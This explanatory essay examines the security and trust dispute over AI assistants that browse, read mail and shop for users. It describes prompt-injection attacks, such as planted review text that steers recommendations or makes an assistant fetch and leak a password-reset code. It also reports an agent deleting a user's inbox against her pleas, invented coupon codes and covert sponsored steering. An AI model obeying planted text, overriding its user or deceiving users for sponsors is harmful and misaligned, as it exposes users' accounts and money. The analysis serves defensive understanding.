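# AI assistants between users and the open web: the security and trust dispute

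## What it means for an AI assistant to stand between a person and the web

An AI assistant is a product that runs on a language model and answers a person's questions or acts for them. Many assistants now reach the open web, the pages and services that anyone can publish and anyone can visit with an ordinary browser. Some also read their users' mail, sign in to shops and make payments. When someone uses the web this way, their requests and the web's replies pass through the assistant. The company that runs it (the provider) can select or change either, which makes the provider an intermediary. Critics, among them the software developer Tom MacWright, argue that this arrangement puts an untrusted party in the middle, and that failures of security and trust follow from its design. Others reply that the web has always had intermediaries, that competition will discipline the providers, or that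 engineers can make assistants safe.

Many people use AI assistants, though the figures come mostly from the providers. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it. OpenAI gave the paying figure at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which collects OpenAI's public statements, lists 100 million weekly users for November 2023 and 800 million for October 2025. These totals overstate how many people reach the web through ChatGPT, since a weekly user may have only wanted help with a letter. Search volume is a more relevant measure. In an interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, the company's consumer product lead Adam Fry put ChatGPT's "search-like" queries at roughly a fifth of Google's.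 This is OpenAI's own count, and Fry defined such queries loosely, as basically anything for which people used to go to a search engine.

### Three routes to the same page

Suppose Ana wants new headphones. With an ordinary browser, she types a shop's address or follows a link, and the browser fetches the page and displays it. She chooses the site, and the shop chooses most of what is on it, but other companies' advertisements and scripts fill in part of nearly every page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites measurements that found such third parties on 92% of pages, and 66 of them on the median site among the thousand most popular. The address bar shows Ana whose site she is on, and only she presses "buy".

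A search engine takes over part of the choosing. It decides which shops appear and in what order, and it sells some of the places. Then it hands Ana a link, she clicks, and from there on she is looking at the shop's own page, as before. The search engine has no means of ordering anything in her name. (Where it prints a generated summary above the links, it is acting as an assistant for that part of the screen.)

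An assistant can take over reading web pages and acting on them, which Ana used to do herself. It picks the search terms, the pages and the passages worth repeating. Ana reads sentences that a model wrote and may never open any of the pages. If she has given the assistant access to her accounts, it can act as her, and a shop receives an order that looks like hers.

### One request, step by step

As a running example, suppose Ana has connected her mail and a shop account to her AI assistant and asks it to find and buy good wireless headphones under $150. The details differ between products, but OpenAI has documented enough about ChatGPT to trace her request from start to finish.

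1. *The request.* Ana's sentence goes to the provider's servers, which place it in the model's context window, the text that the model has before it when it produces its next output. Her sentence has company there: the provider's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and perhaps notes about her that the assistant saved on other days.

2. *The search.* The model writes search queries of its own. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the product typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. In OpenAI's illustration, a biotech researcher's general question about a class of cancer drugs turns into a short keyword query, and then, after a look at the results, into a narrower one that names a specific compound. Saved notes can shape the wording. A user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco,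 and who asks for nearby restaurants, may set off a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. The search provider doesn't get the user's account details or internet address, but it does get the query, with whatever personal detail the model wrote into it.

3. *The pages.* Software fetches some of the results and copies them into the context window, either as text taken from the page's code or as a screenshot. This is the step with no counterpart in ordinary browsing. A browser knows which company supplied each piece of a page. In the copy that reaches the model, as Iqbal points out, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text. By now the window holds words by Ana, the provider, several shops, anonymous reviewers and a few advertisers. If the assistant looked in her mail to see which headphones she bought last time, it holds words by people who have written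 to her, too.

4. *The answer or the action.* If Ana had only asked a question, the model would write a reply with links to its sources, and the request would end there. (OpenAI warns in the same document that its citations can be wrong and advises users to open them.) Since she wants to buy, the model writes a short command instead, such as an instruction to click the element with a certain number, and the program around the model carries out the click. The shop's next page then goes into the context window and the cycle starts again, through the product page, the cart and the checkout.

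5. *The confirmation.* Before it takes an action with consequences, the assistant asks for Ana's approval. In ChatGPT's payment service the user confirms every payment. Ana can check the shop, the item and the price. What she can't see from there is why the assistant passed over the other headphones.

### What the assistant is able to do

How much can go wrong along this path depends mostly on what the assistant is allowed to do at the fourth step, which varies widely between products.

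Some assistants only read pages and write answers, and Ana does the buying herself. A dishonest page can still mislead her through the assistant, and she may buy a bad pair of headphones, but the page can't spend her money itself.

An AI browser has a built-in assistant that can read pages and, in many products, click, type and buy. Some offer little more than a side panel that summarises the open page, while others operate the browser much as the user would, often inside sites where the user has already logged in. ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, had both. At its launch, the developer Simon Willison (2025) described a chat panel beside the page and an experimental "agent mode" that took over the navigation. Users could run agent mode logged out, so that it started with none of their accounts open. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin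 Policy*, compared seven AI browsers and found that the most restrictive ones give the model a limited description of the page in a fixed format.

A connector, which OpenAI calls an "app", gives the assistant access to another account or service, such as mail, a calendar or a shop, without going through a page on the screen. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the permissions a user sets determine when the assistant may read from the account and when it may act there. Connectors matter to the dispute because whatever they fetch goes into the same context window as the web pages. One of the sample tasks in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* is to track a parcel by taking information from a connected mail account to a public tracking page. This is useful, but it also sends information from private mail to a website at the model's discretion.

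The most capable products combine all of this, and they developed quickly. OpenAI's "cloud browser", which the assistant operates on the company's servers, worked only on public pages when it launched in July 2026. If a site required a password or a payment, the task stopped. By August it could sign in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the user's password goes straight to the remote browser without the model seeing it, and that the session stays separate from the tabs and cookies on the user's own computer. By December OpenAI was selling "dots", always-on assistants that watch connected mail and calendars, browse from their own cloud computer, fill in stored passwords with the user's permission and pay through a service called ChatGPT Wallet. Mediasat reports that dots act without waiting for a request. For Ana, this changes the first step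 of the path, because an email written by someone else may now start the assistant.

Payment has been the slowest part. An earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, charged merchants a 4% fee, found few users and closed in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Wallet is open only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. Ana could have ChatGPT pay this way only if she is one of them, and only a fraction of the 1.2 billion could do the same today.

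### The same-origin policy

While the assistant shops, Ana may have her mail open in one browser tab and a review site in another. Both pages run scripts, small programs that a site sends to the browser along with the page. The browser's same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin from reading or changing content from another, where an origin is the combination of scheme (such as "https"), host name and port. The review site's scripts therefore can't read her mail. Roesner and Kohlbrenner explain that even if a malicious site embeds a bank's page in a frame inside its own, the two can't read or interact with each other unless they explicitly allow it. This is largely why people can safely keep a bank and a stranger's website open side by side.

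The policy restricts only scripts. Ana can read a code in her email and type it into a shop's website, and browsers are built on the assumption that she means to. Other protections rely on the same assumption. Iqbal mentions that a browser asks the user before letting a site turn on the camera, and that it requires a real click for certain operations, such as opening a pop-up. An assistant that can read both tabs has the same access as Ana, which is much broader than a script's. How much of the separation between sites remains depends on how each AI browser limits its assistant, and researchers have had to test that product by product.

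### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, message or file that the assistant treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) traces the term to the idea that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, could slip malicious instructions into the conversation, and compares the technique to phishing aimed at the AI instead of a person. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer. In Ana's case, somebody could post a review of a pair of headphones with a line telling any AI system that reads the page to recommend that pair whatever the buyer asked for. A more harmful line could tell it to look in the buyer's mail for a password reset code and enter the code in a form on the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a discontinued product, gives a similar example in which a user asks for a restaurant and a malicious comment directs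 the assistant to fetch a reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile site.

When the line works, it is because the model receives everything in its context window as one stream and cannot reliably tell whose words carry authority. The attacker in the mail example has no access to Ana's account, but the assistant has legitimate access, which the attacker uses through it. Computer security has long called a program that another party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority a confused deputy. The attack in the recommendation example requires no account, so even an assistant that only answers questions is vulnerable to it.

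### The AI browsers on the market at the end of 2026

ChatGPT Atlas no longer exists as a separate product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave about a month's notice that it would stop working on 9 August 2026. Its functions moved into the ChatGPT desktop app, which now has a built-in browser, and into a Chrome extension. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* interpreted the decision as a judgement that people do not necessarily want a separate AI browser and would rather have the same abilities in the software they already use.

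Perplexity's Comet and The Browser Company's Dia are still browsers built around an assistant, but most of the other prominent products add an assistant to an existing browser: Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Microsoft's Edge, Leo in Brave, an AI mode in Firefox, and Claude in Chrome, an extension from Anthropic. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas and six of these products in January and February 2026. Of the seven, they carried out a complete attack only on Atlas, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. That result does not show how the ChatGPT app and Chrome extension handle the same kind of page.

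## The critics' case, premise by premise

On 29 May 2025 Tom MacWright published a post on his website warning against putting a chatbot between people and the internet. Programmers discussed it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage has copied, and quoted two passages. In one, MacWright warned against adding "an untrusted middleman to your information diet and all of your personal communications", and predicted a disaster that would seem obvious to everyone afterwards. In the other, he wrote that "you just don't know" why OpenAI recommends a particular product. OpenAI might have ties to the product, or its maker might pay for the mention. A company might also have spotted OpenAI's web scraper, the program that collects pages for it, and served it a special page to win the recommendation.

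Neither passage mentions prompt injection, or the chance that one failure could hurt many people at once. Other critics supply those points. The combined argument has four premises:

1. *Access.* The assistant becomes a person's route both to information and to private communication.
2. *Opacity.* The person can't see why the assistant said or did something.
3. *Steering.* Providers, sellers and attackers have motives to influence the assistant, and means of doing so.
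4. *Reach.* One success affects many people, or many accounts belonging to one person.

The critics conclude that failures will be systematic. MacWright's two passages cover the premises about access and opacity, and the part of the steering premise that concerns providers and sellers. The argument about attackers comes mainly from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, Simon Willison, and Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who writes as aphyr. The premise about reach has the least support of the four, and critics made their remarks about it mostly when discussing other systems.

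### What "systematic" means

A failure is systematic if it results from the arrangement itself, in which a language model reads strangers' text and then answers or acts for a person, rather than from a bug in one product.

A bug that Willison described shows the difference. An attacker could create a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation that ran the attacker's code when another signed-in user opened it. The code could then take that user's private data or act in their name. OpenAI fixed the bug and paid a $5,000 reward for the report. The flaw was serious, but it was an ordinary mistake in a website's code. Fixing it stopped the attack, and rivals whose code lacked the mistake were never vulnerable to it.

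*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that handles someone's mail. It receives a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an attacker, then delete them and the message itself, and it complies. No line of code is faulty, because following instructions in text is also how the assistant does its job. The cause, which the title refers to, is that data and commands reach the model by the same path. Schneier concludes that any LLM application that processes emails or web pages is vulnerable, whoever built it.

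Schneier and Kingsbury make this claim about current models. Schneier expects that someone will eventually work out how to separate the two paths, and Kingsbury allows that models may one day be predictable enough for the risk to be acceptable.

An attack can be "systematic" even if it rarely works. Suppose a planted instruction works one time in a thousand (an invented figure) and a million people's assistants read it. About a thousand people are harmed, the other 999,000 notice nothing, and the attacker had to write the text only once. Kingsbury makes the same point about safeguards in general: people run these models so often that a filter that stops 99% of bad outputs still lets many through.

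### Access

MacWright's phrase joins web reading and email, which people have mostly kept in separate programs. This matters for security because strangers' text comes in from the web and the information worth stealing is in the email.

The most useful assistants also connect a user's data to the open web most completely. OpenClaw is software that connects a language model to its owner's inbox, browser and files and runs it in a loop. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reports that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, including the calendar and chat apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. Owners who want to reduce this exposure therefore have to give up some of what they installed the program for.

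On the information side, the developer Stefan Judis agrees that search engines became gatekeepers decades ago. But people can still link to a site that Google leaves out, or subscribe to it, as he does through feeds and newsletters. He worries about a time when language models manage all of this content and people stop browsing. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, similarly thinks that websites will largely disappear, and that people who want a restaurant's opening hours will ask the restaurant's AI or have their own AI ask. There would then be no public page to check the answer against.

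For most people this premise is still a forecast. ChatGPT handles far fewer searches than Google, and someone who asks an assistant questions but never connects a mail account has accepted only half of what MacWright describes. Even that half may matter, because, as a reader in the Hacker News thread pointed out, most people now get their information from several sites and feeds, and with AI they may rely on a single source.

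### Opacity, and why people trust the assistant anyway

If Ana asks an AI assistant which headphones to buy, she gets a few fluent sentences. Another reader in the thread compared this to having a human tour guide instead of a printed one. In a printed guide, it is usually easier to spot the advertisements and see how selective the publisher was. You have to take most of what a human guide says at face value, because there is nothing around the words to judge them by.

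The provider knows some of what Ana can't see, such as its standing instructions to the model and its deals with shops. Schneier (2023), in an earlier essay also called *AI and Trust*, lists "secret instructions" among the things users won't know, along with how the company trained the model and what biases the model has. A provider could publish its instructions, or a law could require it to. But publishing them would not explain why the model, given those instructions and a dozen web pages, chose one pair of headphones. Kingsbury thinks nobody, including the companies, really understands how these models work.

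Opacity mainly harms people who aren't suspicious of the assistant, and Schneier's main contribution is an argument that users won't be suspicious. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is reliance on a friend's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence in how a stranger will behave. You can trust a friend to carry a package across town because you know the friend, while you trust the post office to do it because laws and other systems make its behaviour predictable. Schneier says that people often confuse the two kinds of trust, and that companies profit when customers think of them as friends.

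Schneier expects assistants to make the confusion much worse. They talk, and people tend to attribute human qualities to anything that talks. Assistants also need to know more about their users than a search engine or a phone does. And people may have little choice about using them, just as they have little choice about relying on the local police. Schneier uses the term "double agents" for services that work for the user while also secretly working for their owners. In an example close to MacWright's, he asks whether a chatbot suggested a hotel because it was the best deal or because the hotel paid the AI company.

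Schneier's distinction also makes MacWright's word "untrusted" more precise. In Schneier's terms, an untrusted middleman is one that laws and security technology don't yet force to behave predictably, however pleasant it is to talk to.

Schneier bases this argument on psychology and the past conduct of internet companies, and offers no experiments for it. AlgorithmWatch's *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* has a little evidence that points the same way. It cites a 2025 preprint that found all the major language models highly sycophantic, meaning that they flatter and agree with their users. AlgorithmWatch itself infers that this flattery, together with people's tendency to overtrust machines, "probably" makes casual computer users overconfident and more dependent on a system that makes mistakes. It adds that the question needs more research.

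### Steering

The provider has the best means, since it writes the standing instructions and can change them for all its users whenever it likes, and its motive is money. Schneier points to the existing internet, where Google puts paid links at the top of its results and Amazon's searches return products whose sellers bought their placement. He expects assistants to go the same way. This part of the premise was still a prediction in January 2024, when he and Albert Fox Cahn wrote in The Atlantic that the major chatbots did not yet alter their answers to suit their parent companies, but that market pressure might push them to.

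Sellers have an obvious motive, and in MacWright's example they don't need the provider's agreement or a break-in. A website can send one page to a scraper it recognises and another to human visitors. If Ana had doubts and opened the shop's page to check, she would see the version meant for people, which might look fine.

The worry about attackers predates MacWright's post. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) quoted a prediction that letting ChatGPT reach the internet would be "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. Six weeks before MacWright wrote, Alex Komoroske's notes *Bits and Bobs 4/14/25* (2025) called language models "extremely confusable deputies", a play on the security term "confused deputy". Komoroske concluded that a model that has received untrusted input should get no power of any kind.

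Critics disagree about how strict the rule should be. Willison's version forbids giving an assistant private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out all at once, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Kingsbury thinks this is too lenient, because an assistant that can delete mail or run commands is unsafe around strangers' text even if it can't send information out. He argues that people shouldn't give models dangerous power at all, since models also mishandle honest instructions.

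The three parties have very different reasons to hold back. A provider has nearly perfect means to abuse its position, but the risk of losing customers and ending up in court limits its motive. An anonymous attacker has nothing to lose, but depends on a trick that may fail most of the time. Good behaviour by providers is therefore little evidence about attackers, and a better defence against planted text does not stop a provider from selling its recommendations.

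### Reach

The claim about many accounts follows fairly directly from how the products work. An UnHerd article about OpenClaw quotes the security researcher Nathan Hamiel as saying that "these systems are operating as 'you'". He argues that such an assistant works above the protections of the operating system and the browser, so the same-origin policy doesn't apply to it. Someone who tricks Ana's assistant once might then reach her mail, her calendar and her shop account, whereas a thief with one stolen password would usually reach only one of them. But Hamiel was talking about OpenClaw, and some AI browsers restrict the model much more tightly, so how many accounts one trick opens depends on the product.

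Attacks on many people at once are an example of what Schneier calls a "class break", in which a single flaw lets whoever finds it attack every system of the same type. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) gave vulnerability to class breaks as a reason to worry about AI and robots that affect the physical world. He wasn't discussing shopping assistants, but the idea carries over reasonably well, since a trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others. The outcomes are less likely to be the same, because users' assistants differ in their permissions and in the text in their context windows.

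### Theft, commercial bias and error

The critics' examples involve three kinds of harm, and each kind needs a different set of premises.

| Harm | Access | Opacity | Steering | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of money or private data | Needed: the user's accounts as well as strangers' text | Helps the thief, but not needed | Needed: an attacker | Multiplies the losses |
| Commercial bias in answers | Needed for information only | Needed | Needed: a provider or a seller | Makes the bias worth paying for |
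| Error | Needed for damaging actions | Lets false answers pass unnoticed | Not needed | Repeats similar mistakes |

An assistant that can't access Ana's mail can't leak it, whatever is on the page it is reading. Opacity matters little here, because she will discover the theft when the money is gone.

An assistant can give her commercially biased recommendations without access to any of her accounts, and this can go on for years because she wouldn't notice that a pair of headphones was slightly worse. If the assistant told her that the maker had paid, the recommendation would be an ordinary advertisement.

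Errors fit the argument badly because they can happen without anyone steering the assistant. Kingsbury's example is Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, who gave OpenClaw access to her own inbox and watched it delete her email while she pleaded with it to stop. In a smaller case, a reader in the Hacker News thread has a friend in retail who is tired of customers asking about coupon codes and sales that ChatGPT made up. Schneier counts such cases because he uses "integrity", the security term for keeping data correct and unaltered, to cover honest mistakes as well as tampering. In his 2023 essay, he also lists mistaken expertise and incompetence among the ways trust in an AI can fail.

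Critics who include error in their case need the further premise that models make serious mistakes more often than the people they act for, or make mistakes that are harder to undo, since Ana can also delete her own mail by accident. Yue's inbox shows that such a mistake can happen even to someone who works on the problem for a living, but one case can't show whether models make these mistakes more often than people do.

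### Does the conclusion follow?

The four premises alone don't show that the failures are built in. They describe people who want to steer assistants and can do so today. For the failures to be built in, that ability has to last, so the critics must also hold that nobody can remove it without removing what makes the assistant useful.

As it applies to attackers, this is a claim about technology, and it had some early support. In April 2023, MIT Technology Review described how OpenAI used other chatbots to look for ways to make ChatGPT misbehave, and how a new trick turned up for every one the company fixed. Those were mostly jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. The article shows that fixes weren't keeping up with new tricks at the time, but it doesn't show that they never could.

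The claim about providers concerns law and markets. Schneier argues that the market won't produce trustworthy assistants because companies are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with", and that governments have to require them. If governments can do that, biased recommendations come from selling assistants under weak rules rather than from the nature of assistants, and a well-enforced law could stop them without anyone changing the model. The same law would do very little about an anonymous reviewer on another continent.

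The word "failure" can also make the conclusion look stronger than it is. Schneier counts an inability to guarantee integrity as a breach even if nobody has tampered with anything, just as leaving personal data exposed on a website is a breach even if nobody looks. Every current assistant fails by that standard, so the conclusion is nearly automatic, but it isn't evidence of how many people will lose money.

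MacWright's prediction of a disaster is a stronger claim than that the harm is systematic. Card fraud is systematic in the sense defined here, and banks and their customers live with it. To get from small, steady losses to a disaster, the critics need the premise of reach, which MacWright's two passages don't contain.

Not all the critics want people to give up assistants. Schneier is working on one, which he calls an Active Wallet. It would gather a person's data in one store under that person's control, answer questions from it and eventually act on their behalf. He says this will take an extraordinary amount of trust, and his team is building in protections from the beginning. Kingsbury's rule for today's models is harder to meet. Somebody has to supervise them, and they should have no power to do anything that a person couldn't accept or undo. An always-on assistant that starts work by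 itself when an email arrives would break the supervision requirement even if it did nothing wrong.

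## The replies that intermediaries are nothing new or can be made safe

Most replies to the critics appear in the Hacker News thread on MacWright's post, usually in a sentence or two. Providers and a few other writers have made the same points at greater length. None of the five main replies answers the critics' whole argument, because each addresses only one or two of its premises.

### Search engines are intermediaries too

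One reader in the frontpage copy of the thread remarked that MacWright's sentence about an untrusted middleman seemed to fit Google already. Another pointed to social media feed algorithms, which are also untrusted AI between people and the internet.

In the strongest version of this reply, the critics' four premises are all true, but they are also true of Google. It is most people's route to information and, through Gmail, holds much of their mail. Outsiders can't see exactly how it ranks pages, it sells places in its results, and anyone who fools the ranking reaches millions of searchers. People have lived with this for two decades, so if the four premises were enough to produce a disaster, it should have happened by now.

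Critics usually answer that a search engine shows several sources and that people also use several services. Someone who searches for headphones gets a page of links, with the advertisements marked, and clicks through them until they find something suitable. ChatGPT might instead suggest three products.

The claim about the number of sources is weaker than it sounds. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Search, the AI Overviews shown above its results, and Google's Gemini model on 11,500 queries. The ordinary results page listed 8.75 sources on average, the AI Overview 9.24 and Gemini 9.68, but the sources were mostly different. Only 18% of the pages returned by either the AI Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both, and for short product searches, 8% did. The two AI systems drew more on Google's own sites and less on popular,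 government and university sites.

An assistant consults about as many pages as a search engine lists, but it compares them for the user. Ana can open three shops from a list of links and notice that they disagree, whereas an assistant settles the disagreement before she reads anything. Google is moving the same way. Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview, without asking for one, for about half of a sample of real users' queries. The reply that assistants are no different from Google is therefore becoming more accurate, mainly because Google is changing.

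A better answer in the thread came from a reader who trusts Google to act in normal capitalist ways. The reader reasons that Google won't sell a customer's spreadsheets to the highest bidder, because its corporate customers would leave and regulators would step in. The reader doesn't trust a language model even that far, since an assistant with access to mail could send confidential files to a competitor without anyone at the provider having decided to do so. Google's history is a fair guide to commercial bias but not to theft through an assistant, because a search engine never had the power to send anyone's mail. Even on bias, that history is not very comforting, as others in the thread complained that advertising had already spoiled Google's results.

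### Competition and the cost of leaving

A second group of replies accepts that providers could bias their answers but denies that this would be profitable. One reader thought switching took very little effort, so users would leave a provider with obvious advertising almost at once. Another thought the problem exists only where assistants are free, because paying customers can switch providers at the first sign of bad behaviour.

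OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the provider's version of this argument in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025). He said that users consistently named ChatGPT as the technology product they trusted most, which surprised him, given its errors. His explanation was that Google's search ads depend on Google giving a worse answer than it could, while ChatGPT's users pay for it and believe it is at least trying. If OpenAI took money to rank a worse hotel above a better one, he thought, it would probably be "catastrophic" for that relationship. He was comfortable with a commission if it was the same for every hotel and did not influence the recommendation.

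His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, expected competition to push down even the commission. A customer could find the hotel with the best model and then book it through a cheaper assistant, so OpenAI could charge little more than the cheapest service did. Altman agreed that margins would fall. Lower margins would be good for travellers, but they would also reduce what a provider can earn without favouring anyone. Altman was speaking before ChatGPT carried advertisements.

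The argument about paying customers also covers only a small minority, since most of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay.

Critics in the thread doubted that the others would switch. One said most people will use whatever assistant comes with their phone or computer, as they do with browsers. Leaving also gets harder as an assistant accumulates notes about its user. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* describes how Google now lets people import their stored "memories" and chat histories into Gemini from rival products. The feature makes switching easier, but it also suggests that stored notes had been keeping people with their old assistants.

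The more serious objection is that users can only punish what they notice. As one reader put it, they might leave for a competitor that does the same thing more subtly. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that put personalised product placements in its answers, and tested versions of it on 179 people. Participants rated the version with unlabelled advertising as more credible and more helpful than the version with none. When the researchers added a label, trust fell, although about half of the participants still didn't notice any advertising. A market that followed those ratings would have rewarded the chatbot that hid its sponsors. The experiment was a short test of an invented product, so it can't show what people would do after a year with a real one.

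Learning that a product was sponsored doesn't change everyone's mind, either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with a chatbot's help and could then keep it or take a dollar. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the conditions where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Some of those who still kept their book may have done so because they liked it.

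An assistant may also be biased without changing its ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping assistant that could influence the choice only through its questions. Such an assistant might ask Ana how much she cares about battery life, where the sponsored headphones do well, and never mention comfort. She answers truthfully, the assistant follows her answers faithfully, and she still buys the wrong pair. In the simulation, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer by questions did. So this kind of bias doesn't seem to arise easily by accident, though a customer who suspected it would have very little evidence.

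### Engineering the risk down

The large providers reply mainly to the argument about attackers, and they concede much of it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away), is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), by a member of Google's Chrome security team, describes the model that plans the assistant's actions as "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages.

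The critics' argument depends on the claim that nobody can stop attackers without making the assistant useless. The providers answer that they don't need a perfect model, and that it's enough to make attacks difficult and limit what a successful one achieves. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will deceive the worker, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious requests. OpenAI and Google describe several such protections, including training against known attacks, checks on outgoing information, limits on which sites the assistant may use, and confirmations before purchases. OpenAI hopes that users will eventually trust the assistant as they would a competent colleague who is alert to security.

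The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. People can learn to be more careful about scams, which exploit their inattention and trust, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models handle text, and fixing that flaw is the provider's job. The article argues that by treating the two alike, OpenAI shifts responsibility onto its users.

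The point about the cause is correct, but I doubt that it settles much by itself.

A provider can retrain a model for all its users in a single update, which would be impossible with a billion people. But because those users share a model, one trick may work on every copy, whereas each target of an ordinary scam decides separately. Kohlbrenner says in a University of Washington article about the study of AI browsers that assistants still fall for attacks that people wouldn't, though they "may get there in time".

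The complaint about responsibility is stronger. OpenAI advised Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, check every confirmation carefully, and avoid broad requests such as asking the assistant to review their email and take whatever action is needed. A year later it was selling dots, which act on connected mail unprompted. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards enough to justify this, but dots do much of what the company had told users not to ask for.

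### Running the assistant yourself, or proving which code ran

Another reply is that users could verify the assistant instead of trusting the provider. A reader in the thread on frontpage proposed running the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operators can't read. The enclave would use remote attestation to prove to Ana which code was running, and she would encrypt her request so that only the enclave could open it. The provider then couldn't read her conversation or secretly give her different instructions from everyone else's. The reader said that all the parts already existed as open source and only had to be put together.

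Ana could also run a model herself, without a provider. In Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web*, Mike Masnick describes running an open model on his own machine. He finds it slower and less sophisticated, but it works, and he estimates that such models are six months to a year behind the best commercial ones. He anticipates the objection that people who use OpenAI to escape Meta are only "switching landlords", and answers that they don't have to use the big companies' models.

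Either approach would remove much of the opacity and the provider's easiest means of steering, but users could still be steered through the model or the text it reads. Another reader asked how an ordinary user would know that nobody had trained propaganda into the model. Attestation can prove that Ana is using the same model as everyone else, but that model could still favour one brand for all of them. People using the same model may also get different answers, because an assistant's stored notes vary from person to person. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) warns that these notes can affect what people are shown.

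A local assistant also reads the same web pages. A shop can serve a special page to a program on Ana's laptop if it can recognise the program, and a planted instruction works wherever the model runs. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* concludes that moving the model from the cloud to the user's device changes the attacker's way in without removing the risk. Brave makes a competing browser, but the conclusion follows from the way models read text. The paper also notes that a local program which only suggests words can do less damage than one that acts by itself, but that is because its powers are limited, not because it runs locally. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, but Krebs on Security describes it as taking the initiative without waiting for a prompt.

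One proposal in the thread does deal with the sources. Its author imagines a search tool in which each user names people they trust, and results come from those people, the people those people trust, and so on. A user who got a bad result could cut off whoever had led to it. The author admitted that such a tool was unlikely to appear soon.

### The web without an assistant

The last reply is that critics wrongly assume people navigate the web safely by themselves. A reader in the thread objected that hardly anything on the web is trustworthy now, since almost everyone is trying to sell something. An assistant that reads more carefully than its user might reduce the harm overall, even if attackers sometimes fool it.

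The harm from scams is large even without assistants. In *AI Detective Series* (Dreazen 2025), a summary of an OpenAI event, OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs cites $12 billion in reported US scam losses in one year. Losses that large also make "no worse than ordinary online fraud" an undemanding standard for assistants. People already use ChatGPT for protection. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* puts "scam checks" at about 15 million messages a month, and Stubbs estimates that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every scammer who tries to misuse it. An October 2025 OpenAI report gives a more cautious ratio of "up to" three to one.

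These numbers come from the company itself, and they count uses, not money saved or lost. A scammer may send one message to thousands of people, while each check protects only one person. In a survey that OpenAI cites, 78% of older Americans were concerned about scams, but only 16% had used AI to help spot one, compared with 36% of all adults.

The figures support the use of assistants that only read and answer fairly well. Someone can paste a suspicious text message into ChatGPT and ask whether it's genuine without connecting a mail account or letting the assistant click on anything. This offers the protection while avoiding most of the danger of theft, which comes from assistants that can act.

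Calling the unaided web simply dangerous is also misleading. Roesner says that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose you to an attack, but that thirty years of work on browsers have made nearly any site safe to visit. The remaining danger is mostly that of being persuaded to do something harmful. An assistant that obeys text on a page brings back the older danger of being attacked just by visiting a site.

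OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a human employee, though it adds that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective. In the same document, it says filters that scan incoming text usually miss the more developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. An assistant has to solve the same problem to protect its user from scams.

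### The questions on which the sides part

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Providers admit that attackers can fool their models, and several critics expect the technology to improve. The two sides disagree on six questions.

- *Model reliability.* Can a model learn to ignore instructions in the pages it reads? Nobody here claims that it can do so perfectly, so the disagreement is about how rare failures must be when a million assistants may read the same planted text.
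- *Separation between sites.* Does an AI browser still keep Ana's mail apart from a stranger's page? Google thinks it can carry the old boundaries over to assistants, while Roesner calls the current products a big step back.
- *Containment.* When an attack gets through, can the surrounding software keep the loss as small as a capped refund, and still leave an assistant that people want to use?
- *Commercial and outside influence.* Who actually tilts recommendations, and by how much? Altman's argument needs the loss of trust to cost a provider more than sponsors would pay.
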